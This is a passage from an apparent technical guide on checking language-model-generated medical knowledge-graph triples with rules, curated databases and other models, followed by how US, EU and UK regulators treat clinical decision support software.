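A builder can also check the review by planting known errors in it. Suppose the builder adds 100 false triples and the clinicians catch 70 of them. If the clinicians also find 350 real errors, the estimated total number of real errors is 350 / 0.7, or 500. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A triple such as "insulin, treats, broken leg" would make the reviewers look better than they are, so the builder should base the planted errors on mistakes the model has made. After the review, the builder must delete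 every planted triple, including the 30 that the clinicians approved.

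## Checking triples with other models and curated databases

Software can check every triple in a knowledge base of any size by applying rules, looking the triple up in a curated database, or asking another language model whether it is correct. These checks find different errors, but a false triple such as "warfarin, treats, haemorrhage" can pass all of them.

### Rules about types and contradictions

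The simplest rules check each term's type, which is enough to reject "type 2 diabetes, treats, metformin". They need very little computation and give the same result every time.

In *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Das, Atmakuri and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on facts that Gemini 2.0 Flash had extracted from the reports of 40 cancer patients. They found type errors in 25 entities in the pancreatic cancer graph and 41 in the breast cancer graph.

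They wrote the rules in OWL, a standard language for describing concepts and relations. OWL software uses type rules to infer what type a thing is, which can surprise a builder. Given the rule that only drugs treat diseases and the triple "type 2 diabetes, treats, metformin", it infers that type 2 diabetes is a drug. It reports an error only if the builder has also stated that nothing can be both a drug and a disease.

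Rules can also find triples that contradict each other. If a knowledge base contains both "warfarin, treats, haemorrhage" and "warfarin, causes, haemorrhage", software can flag the pair, but it can't tell which triple is wrong. Sometimes both triples are true. Flecainide, for example, can both treat and cause irregular heart rhythms. A person should look at the pair before anyone deletes either triple. Rules can't find a false triple this way if the model didn't also produce a triple that contradicts it.

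Another warning sign is a loop, in which one condition causes a second and the second eventually causes the first. *MedG–KRP* (Rosenbaum, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked three models for the causes and effects of 20 conditions and counted the loops in the resulting graphs. PalmyraMed, a medical model, produced a liver cancer graph with more than a million loops, while most of its other graphs had fewer than 100. Some loops are real. For example, heart failure can damage the kidneys, and kidney disease can worsen heart failure. A very high count suggests that the model links concepts too freely, but it does not show which links are false.

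These rules all detect triples that cannot be true. A type rule still accepts the false triple "warfarin, treats, haemorrhage" because it links a drug to a medical condition, as a "treats" triple should.

### Scores based on a kidney disease terminology

In *A multi-view validation framework for LLM-generated knowledge graphs of chronic kidney disease*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write triples about the drugs, diagnoses and procedures in kidney patients' hospital records, then gave each triple three scores. Two of the scores use a curated terminology that arranges kidney disease concepts in a hierarchy.

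| Score | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | How close the subject's vector plus the relation's vector comes to the object's vector | 0.79 |
| Type compatibility | How many categories the subject and object share | 0.84 |
| Structural importance | How well connected the subject and object are in the terminology | 0.94 |

These high averages do not measure precision. The type score is the Jaccard similarity between the categories of the subject and those of the object. Two diseases usually share more categories than a drug and a disease do, so "type 1 diabetes, treats, type 2 diabetes" could score higher than "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes". Neither this score nor the structural one uses the relation, so changing "treats" to "causes" would not affect them.

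The plausibility score does include the relation, but it relies on a doubtful assumption. Its formula comes from TransE, which trains vectors so that subject plus relation roughly equals object when a triple is true. Kumar and colleagues took their vectors from PubMedBERT, a language model without that training. They also describe rescaling the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, yet they report a range of 0.75 to 0.83, so it is unclear how they calculated the published figures.

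No experts judged the triples, and the study did not test whether false triples scored lower than true ones. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not detect contradictions or outdated relations. A builder could review triples with low scores, but a high score is weak evidence that a triple is correct.

### FAITH and paths through UMLS

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, tested a method called FAITH that compares each triple more directly with a curated source. GPT-4o splits a medical answer into triples, and the software matches their terms to concepts in UMLS. It then finds the shortest path between the subject and the object and calculates:

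Score = similarity / total cost of the steps on the path

Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the triple's relation and the relations on the path. A step gets a larger penalty if it leads to a very general intermediate concept, or if its relation has little connection with the triple's relation elsewhere in the graph.

For example, suppose an ordinary step counts as 1. A direct link with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.9. A two-step path with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.6/2, or 0.3. If the concept in the middle is as general as "disease", the first step might count as 2.7, and the score falls to 0.6/3.7, or 0.16.

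Twenty UK clinicians rated answers to medical questions, some written by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 and some official. FAITH's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.70, higher than any other method in the comparison. The clinicians also picked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer, and that claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time. This result is less impressive if the answers were short, because five claims chosen at random from an answer with eight would include the worst one 63% of the time.

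If FAITH cannot match both terms in a claim to UMLS, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. Its results also got worse when Zhou and colleagues removed 20% of the concepts from UMLS or added 20% more links at random.

Comparing relations by their vectors can also miss contradictions. "Indicated for" and "contraindicated in" have opposite meanings but appear in similar sentences, so their vectors may be close together. A false "treats" triple could then get a high score from a link that contradicts it. A builder with a fixed list of relations can avoid this by recording which ones conflict.

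### Looking for both terms in the same abstract

Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025), in *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, used a much looser test. They had ChatGPT models produce 2,625 pairs of diseases and drugs, and several thousand pairs of diseases with genes or symptoms. They then looked up each term in a curated terminology and found about 91% of the drug names but only 61% of the symptoms. Many of the unmatched symptoms were in everyday language, such as "sad mood" for depression.

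The terminologies do not list which drugs treat which diseases, so the researchers searched PubMed abstracts for each pair. They counted a pair as verified if both terms appeared in at least one abstract. By this standard, they verified 90% of the disease–drug pairs and 62% of the disease–symptom pairs using abstracts from 2020 to 2024.

The test shows that the two terms occur together, but not why. Warfarin and haemorrhage appear together in many abstracts because warfarin can cause bleeding, so the search would verify the pair even if the stored relation were "treats". The paper's examples of ChatGPT's output also look wrong. They link breast cancer, asthma and high cholesterol with carbamazepine, zidovudine and fluoxetine, which are drugs for epilepsy, HIV and depression.

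### Why absence does not prove a triple false

Hamed and colleagues treat a pair they cannot find as unverified rather than wrong. In one of their examples, losartan and hypertensive heart disease rarely appeared together in the abstracts, although losartan is a standard drug for high blood pressure. A curated database can also lack a correct triple because the research is new, nobody has added it yet, or the database uses a different name or code.

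How strongly a missing match suggests an error depends on how complete the reference database is. Suppose a knowledge base has 10,000 triples, of which 9,500 are correct, and a reference graph contains 60% of the correct ones and none of the 500 wrong ones. Then 3,800 correct triples and all 500 wrong ones will have no match. About 12% of the unmatched triples are wrong, so deleting every unmatched triple would remove more than seven correct triples for each wrong one.

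UMLS contained only about 11% of the true relationships in Alber and colleagues' test. At that coverage, the software would find no match for 8,955 of the 10,000 triples, and 5.6% of those would be wrong, compared with 5% of the whole knowledge base. A missing match would therefore give the builder almost no help in finding errors.

Comparing models' output with an incomplete reference can also rank the models in the wrong order. In Rosenbaum and colleagues' study, three medical students rated the accuracy of each of the 60 graphs, and the researchers then compared the graphs with BIOS, a large biomedical knowledge graph. The students' ratings and the comparison with BIOS ranked the models in opposite orders.

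| Model | Accuracy rated by students (1 to 4) | Precision against BIOS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.37 | 0.163 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.28 | 0.201 |
| PalmyraMed 70B | 3.13 | 0.243 |

The comparison with BIOS was generous in accepting a link if any path of up to seven steps joined the two concepts, in either direction. But if a term had no match in BIOS, every link to that term counted as wrong. Rosenbaum and colleagues suggest that PalmyraMed did better because its training had given it vocabulary closer to that of BIOS. The models tested are old, but any model can score lower when its wording differs from the reference. The students' scores were close together, so they do not show that GPT-4 was much more accurate.

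### Asking another model

A language model can judge triples that no database contains. Das and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 3 vote on each fact from the cancer reports, and accepted those that at least two models approved. Gemini had also extracted the facts, so when it approved one, only one of the other two models had to agree.

The consensus check put factual accuracy at 98–100% for Gemini, 94–96% for Grok and 85–92% for GPT-4o. A separate comparison with the text of the reports found only about 73% of the extracted attributes correct. Another table in the paper puts GPT-4o's share of correct attributes at 18%. These figures are too inconsistent to show how well the consensus check worked. The study also dealt with facts about individual patients, which a model can check against a single report.

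Kang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer test in *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management*. They used DeepSeek V3.2-Exp to extract triples about diet, exercise and other habits from roughly 170,000 PubMed abstracts. GPT-5.2 then checked whether each triple used the right types of concept and relation and whether the abstract supported it. If GPT-5.2 found an error, a model rewrote the triple.

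Three experts annotated 200 of the abstracts by hand, which made it possible to see what happened to each of the 631 triples extracted from them.

| Triple before the check | Result of the check | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Left alone | 546 |
| Correct | Flagged and rewritten into a wrong triple | 11 |
| Wrong | Flagged and corrected | 29 |
| Wrong | Flagged but still wrong after rewriting | 3 |
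| Wrong | Not flagged | 42 |

The check raised precision from 88% to 91%. GPT-5.2 flagged only 32 of the 74 errors, or 43%. Many of the original errors were triples that omitted a condition, such as which patients a finding applied to, and none of the checks tested specifically for missing conditions. A newer model or a better prompt might catch more.

Automatic rewriting also introduced errors into all 11 correct triples that GPT-5.2 had flagged. If a person had instead reviewed the 43 flagged triples, 7% of the total, and judged each one correctly, precision would have reached 93%. A model's flags are therefore more useful for choosing which triples a person should review than for changing triples automatically.

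Judges can also reject far more correct triples than GPT-5.2 did. In Belova and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B approved only about half of a set of curated UMLS triples.

### Errors that models share

Adding more judges helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose three models check every wrong triple, each misses 10% of them, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least two of them miss a wrong triple is:

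3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The majority then misses 2.8% of the errors. If all three models miss the same triples, the majority misses 10%, which is no better than one model.

Language models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

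Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two weak judges with two strong ones may therefore give better judges that are less independent. They also found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

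More recent studies express this loss as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models on a general text task, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so even a unanimous vote was sometimes mistaken. As more models are added, the effective number of judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.39 no panel could be worth more than about 2.6 independent judges.

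The same correlation would affect the three checkers. Suppose they act as one model in 39% of cases and make independent mistakes in the rest. A majority vote would then miss 0.39 × 10% + 0.61 × 2.8%, or about 5.6% of the errors. This is twice the 2.8% for independent models but still below the 10% for a single model.

Choosing models from different companies may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it still beat every individual judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found more shared errors within families in one dataset and slightly fewer in another. Its ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

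None of these three studies tested medical triples, where the correlation could be higher or lower, but there are signs of the same problem in medicine. Three models made the same 82 errors when they read Hu and colleagues' diabetes guideline, and the models in Yao and colleagues' study agreed with each other far more than with the reference graph.

Builders sometimes treat closely related models as separate reviewers. In *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) used two Qwen models to decide which triples to remove from graphs of diabetes and gastroparesis (slow emptying of the stomach). They describe the second model's check as an independent review within the same model family. It may catch some of the first model's mistakes, but any false claim that both models learned in training will stay in the graph.

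Adding a different kind of check should give more independence than adding another model. A type rule does not depend on what a model learned, and a drug label can contradict all the models. Giving the judge the source passage also helps, unless the passage is wrong or outdated.

### Putting doubtful and dangerous triples first

The checks can determine the order in which clinicians read the triples. A reasonable priority is:

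Priority = probability that the triple is wrong × harm if it is wrong

For example, suppose a triple about warfarin has a 4% chance of being wrong and a harm rating of 100, while one about a skin cream has a 30% chance and a rating of 2. Their priorities are 4 and 0.6, so clinicians would read the warfarin triple first, even though it is more likely to be correct. Clinicians have to set the harm ratings separately for each query.

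A builder could run the checks in this order:

1. Rules reject codes that do not exist and impossible types before any clinician sees them. Contradictory pairs go near the top of the list.
2. The software looks for each remaining triple in curated databases. A match with the same relation lowers its priority, and a match with a conflicting relation raises it sharply. A missing match changes little unless the database is nearly complete for that relation.
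3. Models from different families judge each triple against its source passage. An objection from any one of them raises the priority, because a false alarm costs only a review.

The comparison should also start from the curated drug database, with software listing every contraindication that has no matching triple in the knowledge base. Rules and model judges cannot find these omissions. Even an incomplete database is useful here, since each contraindication it does contain is worth checking.

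There is some evidence that sorting triples concentrates the errors. Kang and colleagues gave each triple a confidence score based on the number and type of studies behind it. A randomised trial counted for 0.90, for example, and a case report for 0.30. They combined the studies with the same formula as MedKGent. After GPT-5.2's check, the remaining errors were spread as follows:

| Confidence score | Triples | Wrong triples | Error rate |
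|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 124 | 20 | 16.1% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 327 | 26 | 8.0% |
| Above 0.8 | 180 | 10 | 5.6% |

A reviewer who started with the lowest group would find 36% of the errors in 20% of the triples, almost twice as many as in a random sample of the same size. But most of the errors were in the other two groups. The score also doesn't measure harm, so a dangerous triple supported by several trials would come late in the list.

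Marchesin and colleagues grouped triples by model votes to estimate accuracy, but their approach also supports sorting. No published study appears to have tested whether clinicians remove more of the dangerous errors in the same amount of time when a medical knowledge base is sorted by doubt and harm.

Clinicians also need to read a random sample of the triples that pass every check. In Kang and colleagues' test, 42 of the 588 triples that GPT-5.2 did not flag were wrong, an error rate of 7%, compared with 12% before the check. A clinician who read only the flagged triples would have missed all 42.

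## What medical device and health IT regulators require

Most knowledge bases will still contain some wrong triples after clinicians and software have checked them. Whether a regulator examines the software before hospitals use it depends mainly on what it does with the triples. US, EU and UK laws all treat some decision support software as a medical device, but they differ on which software counts.

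### The four US criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to the 6 January version. As guidance, it does not bind manufacturers, but it shows how the agency is likely to treat a product.

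Software qualifies for this exclusion from device regulation only if it meets all four criteria. The table applies them to the query for untreated type 2 diabetes.

| Criterion | What the law asks | The untreated-diabetes query |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing | Passes, because it reads only diagnoses and prescriptions |
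| Medical information | It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient or other medical information, such as studies and guidelines | Depends on where the triples came from and who checked them |
| Recommendation | It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Passes if it offers options and leaves the decision to the clinician |
| Reviewable basis | The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation and does not rely primarily on it | Depends on what the software shows alongside the notice |

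The FDA counts a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but it treats the readings of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Adding those readings to the query would therefore make the software a device. Software that advises patients or their carers instead of professionals is also outside the exclusion from the device definition.

Several of the FDA's examples of non-device software resemble queries to a medical knowledge base. One lists approved treatments for a patient with asthma. Another warns that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker. A third matches a patient's diagnosis to treatment guidelines.

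Most of these examples name an accepted source, such as a guideline or the current drug label. A list of treatments drawn from "treats" triples is comparable to them only if the triples agree with such a source. The triple "metformin, treats, polycystic ovary syndrome" would not fit an example limited to approved uses, but it might fit one based on guidelines.

A product that fails a criterion can still be sold if its manufacturer meets the requirements for devices, which may include giving the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness beforehand.

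Quality reports probably face less oversight. Another part of the Cures Act excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility from the definition of a medical device, including software that handles information about patient populations. A report on the share of heart patients who take a recommended drug would probably qualify, even though errors are harder to notice in such reports than in any other use.

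### Whether unsourced triples could qualify

The criterion on medical information is the hardest for triples recalled from a language model to meet. Besides studies and guidelines, the FDA accepts other evidence-based material if it is "independently verified and validated as accurate, reliable, not omitting material information". The agency does not discuss knowledge bases filled by language models, so any conclusion about them is an inference from this wording.

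A builder could argue that the test concerns the information, regardless of who or what drafted it. A textbook author may write a sentence from memory, and it becomes acceptable because editors and reviewers check it. On this view, a triple that a model generated can qualify once a clinician has confirmed it against good evidence. The law also gives studies and guidelines only as examples of medical information, which leaves room for other kinds.

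The opposing argument is that an unsourced triple has no evidence attached. The FDA says that software that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis is a device if it uses information that nobody can verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources". Its examples include peer-reviewed literature, guidelines, and reference works from accredited medical institutions, government agencies and professional bodies. A language model's training text contains much of this material, but also blog posts and outdated advice, and the builder cannot tell which produced a given triple.

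The opposing argument is stronger for triples that nobody has checked individually. If clinicians review 3,000 random triples out of 100,000 and find no errors, they have good evidence about the overall error rate, but they have not verified the other 97,000. The FDA sets no minimum precision and does not specify whether validation must cover each statement or only the collection as a whole. A second language model's approval would only weakly support a claim of independent verification, because models share many of their errors.

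Even a correct triple with a source can fall short of "not omitting material information." For example, "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes" leaves out the label's limit on kidney function, which a regulator could reasonably consider material. The builder would then need to store the limit in an added field or show the relevant part of the label next to the recommendation.

Triples that come straight from a model probably do not qualify. A triple is much more likely to qualify if a clinician has matched it to a current label or guideline and the software displays that source. Recall is most useful for rare diseases, but triples on those diseases will be the hardest to match to an accepted source, which makes recall less appealing.

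### What the clinician must be able to review

To meet the criterion on a reviewable basis, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the following in plain language:

- the intended use, the intended users and the patients it covers
- the patient data it needs and how good those data must be
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the results of any clinical studies
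- the facts about the individual patient behind each recommendation, and any data that are missing

For the untreated-diabetes notice, the last item means showing that the software found a diabetes code in the record, which drugs it looked for, and that it found none of them. The software should also warn the clinician if the patient's prescriptions from other clinics are missing from the record.

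A clinician who read that "a language model generated our treatment list" would learn how the builder obtained the triples, but would get no help judging whether a particular drug is suitable. In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks approved treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. The software is still a device because it does not provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show the drugs' warnings. A knowledge base with no sources would give the clinician even less to review.

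Builders also have to keep sources current. The FDA wants software to display the source of its information prominently and recommends that drug-interaction alerts link directly to a trusted, up-to-date source. Its example is DailyMed, the US government's website for drug labels.

DailyMed gives every label a permanent identifier and a version number that changes with each revision. If the builder stores both with each triple, the software can use the identifier to link to the current label and the version number to identify the text that supported the triple. If the current version differs from the stored one, the software can send the triple for review. Without this comparison, the link could show the clinician a page that contradicts the advice beside it.

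The criterion does little about silent errors. The FDA recognises that automation bias can lead clinicians to miss a necessary action because the software did not prompt them. But clinicians can only review the basis of recommendations they see, so software could have good sources for every notice it shows and still fail to flag a patient who is bleeding.

### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

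The FDA considers that software for critical, urgent decisions fails the criterion that clinicians be able to review the basis for its recommendations, because they are unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, however good its sources are. An alert about a bleeding patient on warfarin could meet or fail the criterion, depending on how it is used. A weekly list for a pharmacist to review would leave time to check, but an alarm in an emergency department would not.

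Whether software is regulated as a device can depend more on how soon the predicted event would occur than on the medical condition involved. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems can avoid regulation, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device.

Under the criterion on recommendations, the FDA normally expects software to offer options, and treats a single specific instruction as a sign that the software directs the clinician's judgement. The January 2026 guidance makes an exception when only one option is clinically appropriate. In that case, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if the software meets the other criteria. The guidance's examples include software that recommends one approved antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

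This exception is enforcement discretion and doesn't change the law. The software may still be a device, and the agency could change its policy.

Missing triples make the exception risky for a knowledge base. Suppose a disease has four suitable drugs, but the model recalled only one. The software will present that drug as the only option. The exception would not apply, because it depends on how many options are medically appropriate, not on how many the knowledge base contains. A builder therefore needs good evidence of coverage before relying on the exception.

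### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that covers devices using language models, among other generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency leaves open whether current law would allow the approaches it discusses. The paper lists 26 questions, and the comment period closed on 19 October.

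*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) outlines a way to rate risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences could be if someone relies on a wrong output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, gives some of the examples in the FDA's paper. Advice on adjusting an insulin dose carries high risk and advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries low risk, although both are only information. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

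Careful wording does not necessarily lower the rating. The FDA notes that an output can direct action without words such as "recommend" or "should", according to a summary by the law firm Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A notice reading "diabetes, no treatment found, metformin available" might count as directing action even though it contains no instruction.

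Before a product goes on sale, the FDA would assess its competence in a way loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first test the product on benchmarks outside clinical care. Innolitics lists ten areas for these tests, including three that are known weaknesses of triples: knowledge of current guidelines and contraindications, doses adjusted for kidney function, and false confidence about outdated information.

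The manufacturer would then confirm the results in clinical conditions. It could run the software on past patient data, run it alongside normal care with its output hidden, or conduct a prospective clinical study, which the FDA would not require for every product.

The agency wants to evaluate the finished product as hospitals would use it, not the language model alone. A high score for GPT-6.2 on a medical exam would therefore be weak evidence of how well a product built with it works. The product's codes, queries and missing conditions can all cause errors that the exam does not test for.

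Language models could grade some of the tests if they meet the same standards of independence as human experts. Innolitics describes these standards as independence from both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Such independence would prevent some conflicts of interest, but the grader and the model being tested could still make the same errors.

### Monitoring after sale and files on foundation models

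The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors the product more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports this approach, which would also reduce its clients' costs before launch. Lenz points out that the FDA has suggested similar arrangements before but has been reluctant to adopt them.

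For a knowledge base, the choice of sample would decide whether such monitoring works. Suppose a query examines 10,000 patients, flags 1,000 and wrongly leaves out 50 of the other 9,000. If clinicians review 300 random unflagged patients as well as the flagged ones, the chance that they find none of the 50 is about:

(1 − 50/9,000)^300 ≈ 0.19

They would therefore have roughly an 81% chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognise the error when they see it.

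Under another proposal, the developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which companies build products, could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about the model. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. According to Hall Render, it could include the origin of the training data, known limitations, results on health care benchmarks and commitments about updates. Submitting the file would not get the model approved for any medical use, and manufacturers would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective.

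Such a file could help a builder judge how recent a model's medical knowledge is. It would not identify the source of any individual triple, because information about a whole training collection does not show which document led the model to link a drug with a disease.

### Products that used a model only during construction

A language model can build a knowledge base that clinicians then use without any model running. It is unclear whether the FDA's discussion paper covers such a product. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper's definition requires generative AI to be "integral to the device's output or functionality".

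A broad reading of the rules would include the knowledge base. If a model wrote every "treats" triple, the software's treatment lists consist entirely of the model's statements. It would be odd for regulators to pay less attention to a false statement because a builder stored it in advance instead of generating it on request.

A narrow reading fits the rest of the paper better. Hall Render describes the features that concern the FDA, such as open-ended inputs, different outputs for similar prompts, and changes when a developer updates the model. A fixed query on stored triples has none of these features. A very broad definition could also include any device whose programmers used AI to write its code, which would cover a large share of new software. The FDA could separate the two cases by treating triples as medical content and code as part of the engineering, but the definition does not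 do so.

The narrow reading therefore seems more likely, though the wording does not rule out the broad one. A product that sends each patient's record to a model and uses a knowledge graph to support the answer more clearly meets the definition, provided it is a device.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions are devices. The four criteria remain the starting point for a stored knowledge base. If the knowledge base fails any of them, the ordinary device rules apply whether or not the FDA considers it a generative AI device.

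Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, a conversational system, in December 2025. In UpDoc, a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol controls the medical decisions. Its clearance is a poor precedent for a knowledge base filled by a model, because there the model supplies the medical content and the software around the triples is fixed.

### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, health care providers and device companies among the respondents.

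The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that other groups of health care providers want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of their products, because the companies are best able to evaluate them.

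That argument is persuasive for a stored knowledge base. A clinician can question a recommendation on the screen, but only the builder can inspect every triple, rerun the checks and see which patients the query left out.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales but asks for objective criteria for placing a product on them, with worked examples from different fields of medicine. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design products around the categories instead of the real risk. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency", which might suggest that software has human-like ability.

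The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device, including under the 2016 exclusions, before rating its risk. In the Chamber's view, the use of generative AI should not settle that question by itself. This approach would help only builders whose triples have good sources, because their software would be judged by the same four criteria as any other decision support.

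Lenz raises a more basic problem. Manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from a product's design requirements, but the paper does not explain how to write such requirements for software with varied outputs. They are easier to write for a knowledge base. A builder can require, for example, that the software show a warning for every contraindication on a drug's current label, then count the missing warnings.

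A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the feedback would inform future guidance. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on earlier kinds of AI in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

### US rules on source attributes

The US federal office for health IT, known as ASTP/ONC, also runs a voluntary certification programme for health record software. Medicare's payment rules give hospitals strong reasons to use certified products. In January 2024 the office published the HTI-1 rule, which requires certified software to give users information, called source attributes, about the decision support it includes.

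HTI-1 lists 13 attributes for the decision support it calls evidence-based. These include a bibliographic citation, the developer, the source of funding, and the dates of release and revision. The rule lists 31 attributes for predictive decision support, including ones on the training data, testing, fairness and plans for updates. Developers must also manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply.

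A knowledge base filled by a language model has features of both the predictive and evidence-based types. HTI-1 defines predictive decision support as technology based on algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data and then produce an output, such as a recommendation. A language model derived the link between metformin and diabetes from training data, which suggests the predictive type. But the clinician's software only looks up the stored link, as it would if an expert had typed it in, which suggests the evidence-based type. Triples extracted from guidelines fit the evidence-based type better than triples the model recalled from its training.

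Under either reading, the builder needs provenance, because an evidence-based alert needs a citation and a triple the model recalled has none until someone finds one. A single citation for the whole untreated-disease query would be of little use, because the query relies on different evidence for each disease. The builder would need to store a source and date with each triple, or at least with each disease. HTI-1 sets no minimum precision, so a false triple with complete attributes could still satisfy it.

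These duties may not last, because in December 2025 ASTP/ONC proposed HTI-5, which would remove many certification requirements, including what the office calls "model card" requirements for AI. Builders need to check whether a final rule has changed HTI-1 before designing a product around it. Even if HTI-1's requirements are removed, builders would still need sources to meet the FDA's criterion that the basis for a recommendation be reviewable.

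### The European Union

EU law has no equivalent of the US exclusion for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. EU guidance describes decision support as software that combines medical knowledge databases and algorithms with data about a patient, and the untreated-diabetes query closely fits that description.

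The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar product in 2017, under the earlier device law. It ruled that the software was a medical device because it used patients' data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it did not act on the human body. A knowledge base that clinicians only search, like an electronic textbook, would probably not be a device, but its triples would become part of one if software applied them to a patient's record.

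The regulation then sets a risk class by the harm that a wrong decision could cause:

| Possible result of the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in all three classes. A query about skin creams might be in class IIa, while one that can fail to identify a patient who is bleeding on warfarin could be in class III. The manufacturer has to manage risks, provide clinical evidence and monitor the product after sale. For the knowledge base, this means documenting how the builder obtained and checked the triples, how errors could harm patients, and how corrections reach hospitals.

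The EU's AI Act of 2024 also treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. Whether a stored knowledge base counts as AI depends on more than the use of a language model. The Act's introduction includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, but excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. Software that chains triples together to suggest a diagnosis is therefore likely to count, but it is less clear whether a simple lookup of treatments would.

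A high-risk system needs technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. The logs could help with silent errors if they record which triple led the software to count a patient as treated. The Act's detailed rules on data quality are less certain to help, because they mainly concern data for training, validating and testing models. If a system involves no training, they apply only to the test data. A builder who takes triples from another company's model may be able to argue that the rules do not cover those triples.

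The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed changes to the device regulation that would stop most of the high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices. Neither proposal would remove decision support from device regulation altogether, but manufacturers should check the current text of both laws.

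### The United Kingdom

The UK regulator, the MHRA, also looks at what the software does with the information. Under its guidance, decision support is likely to be a device if it applies automated reasoning, such as a calculation or an algorithm, to a patient's data. Software that only provides reference information, leaving clinicians to rely on their own knowledge, may not be a device. The rules would therefore probably cover the untreated-diabetes query but not a searchable list of drugs.

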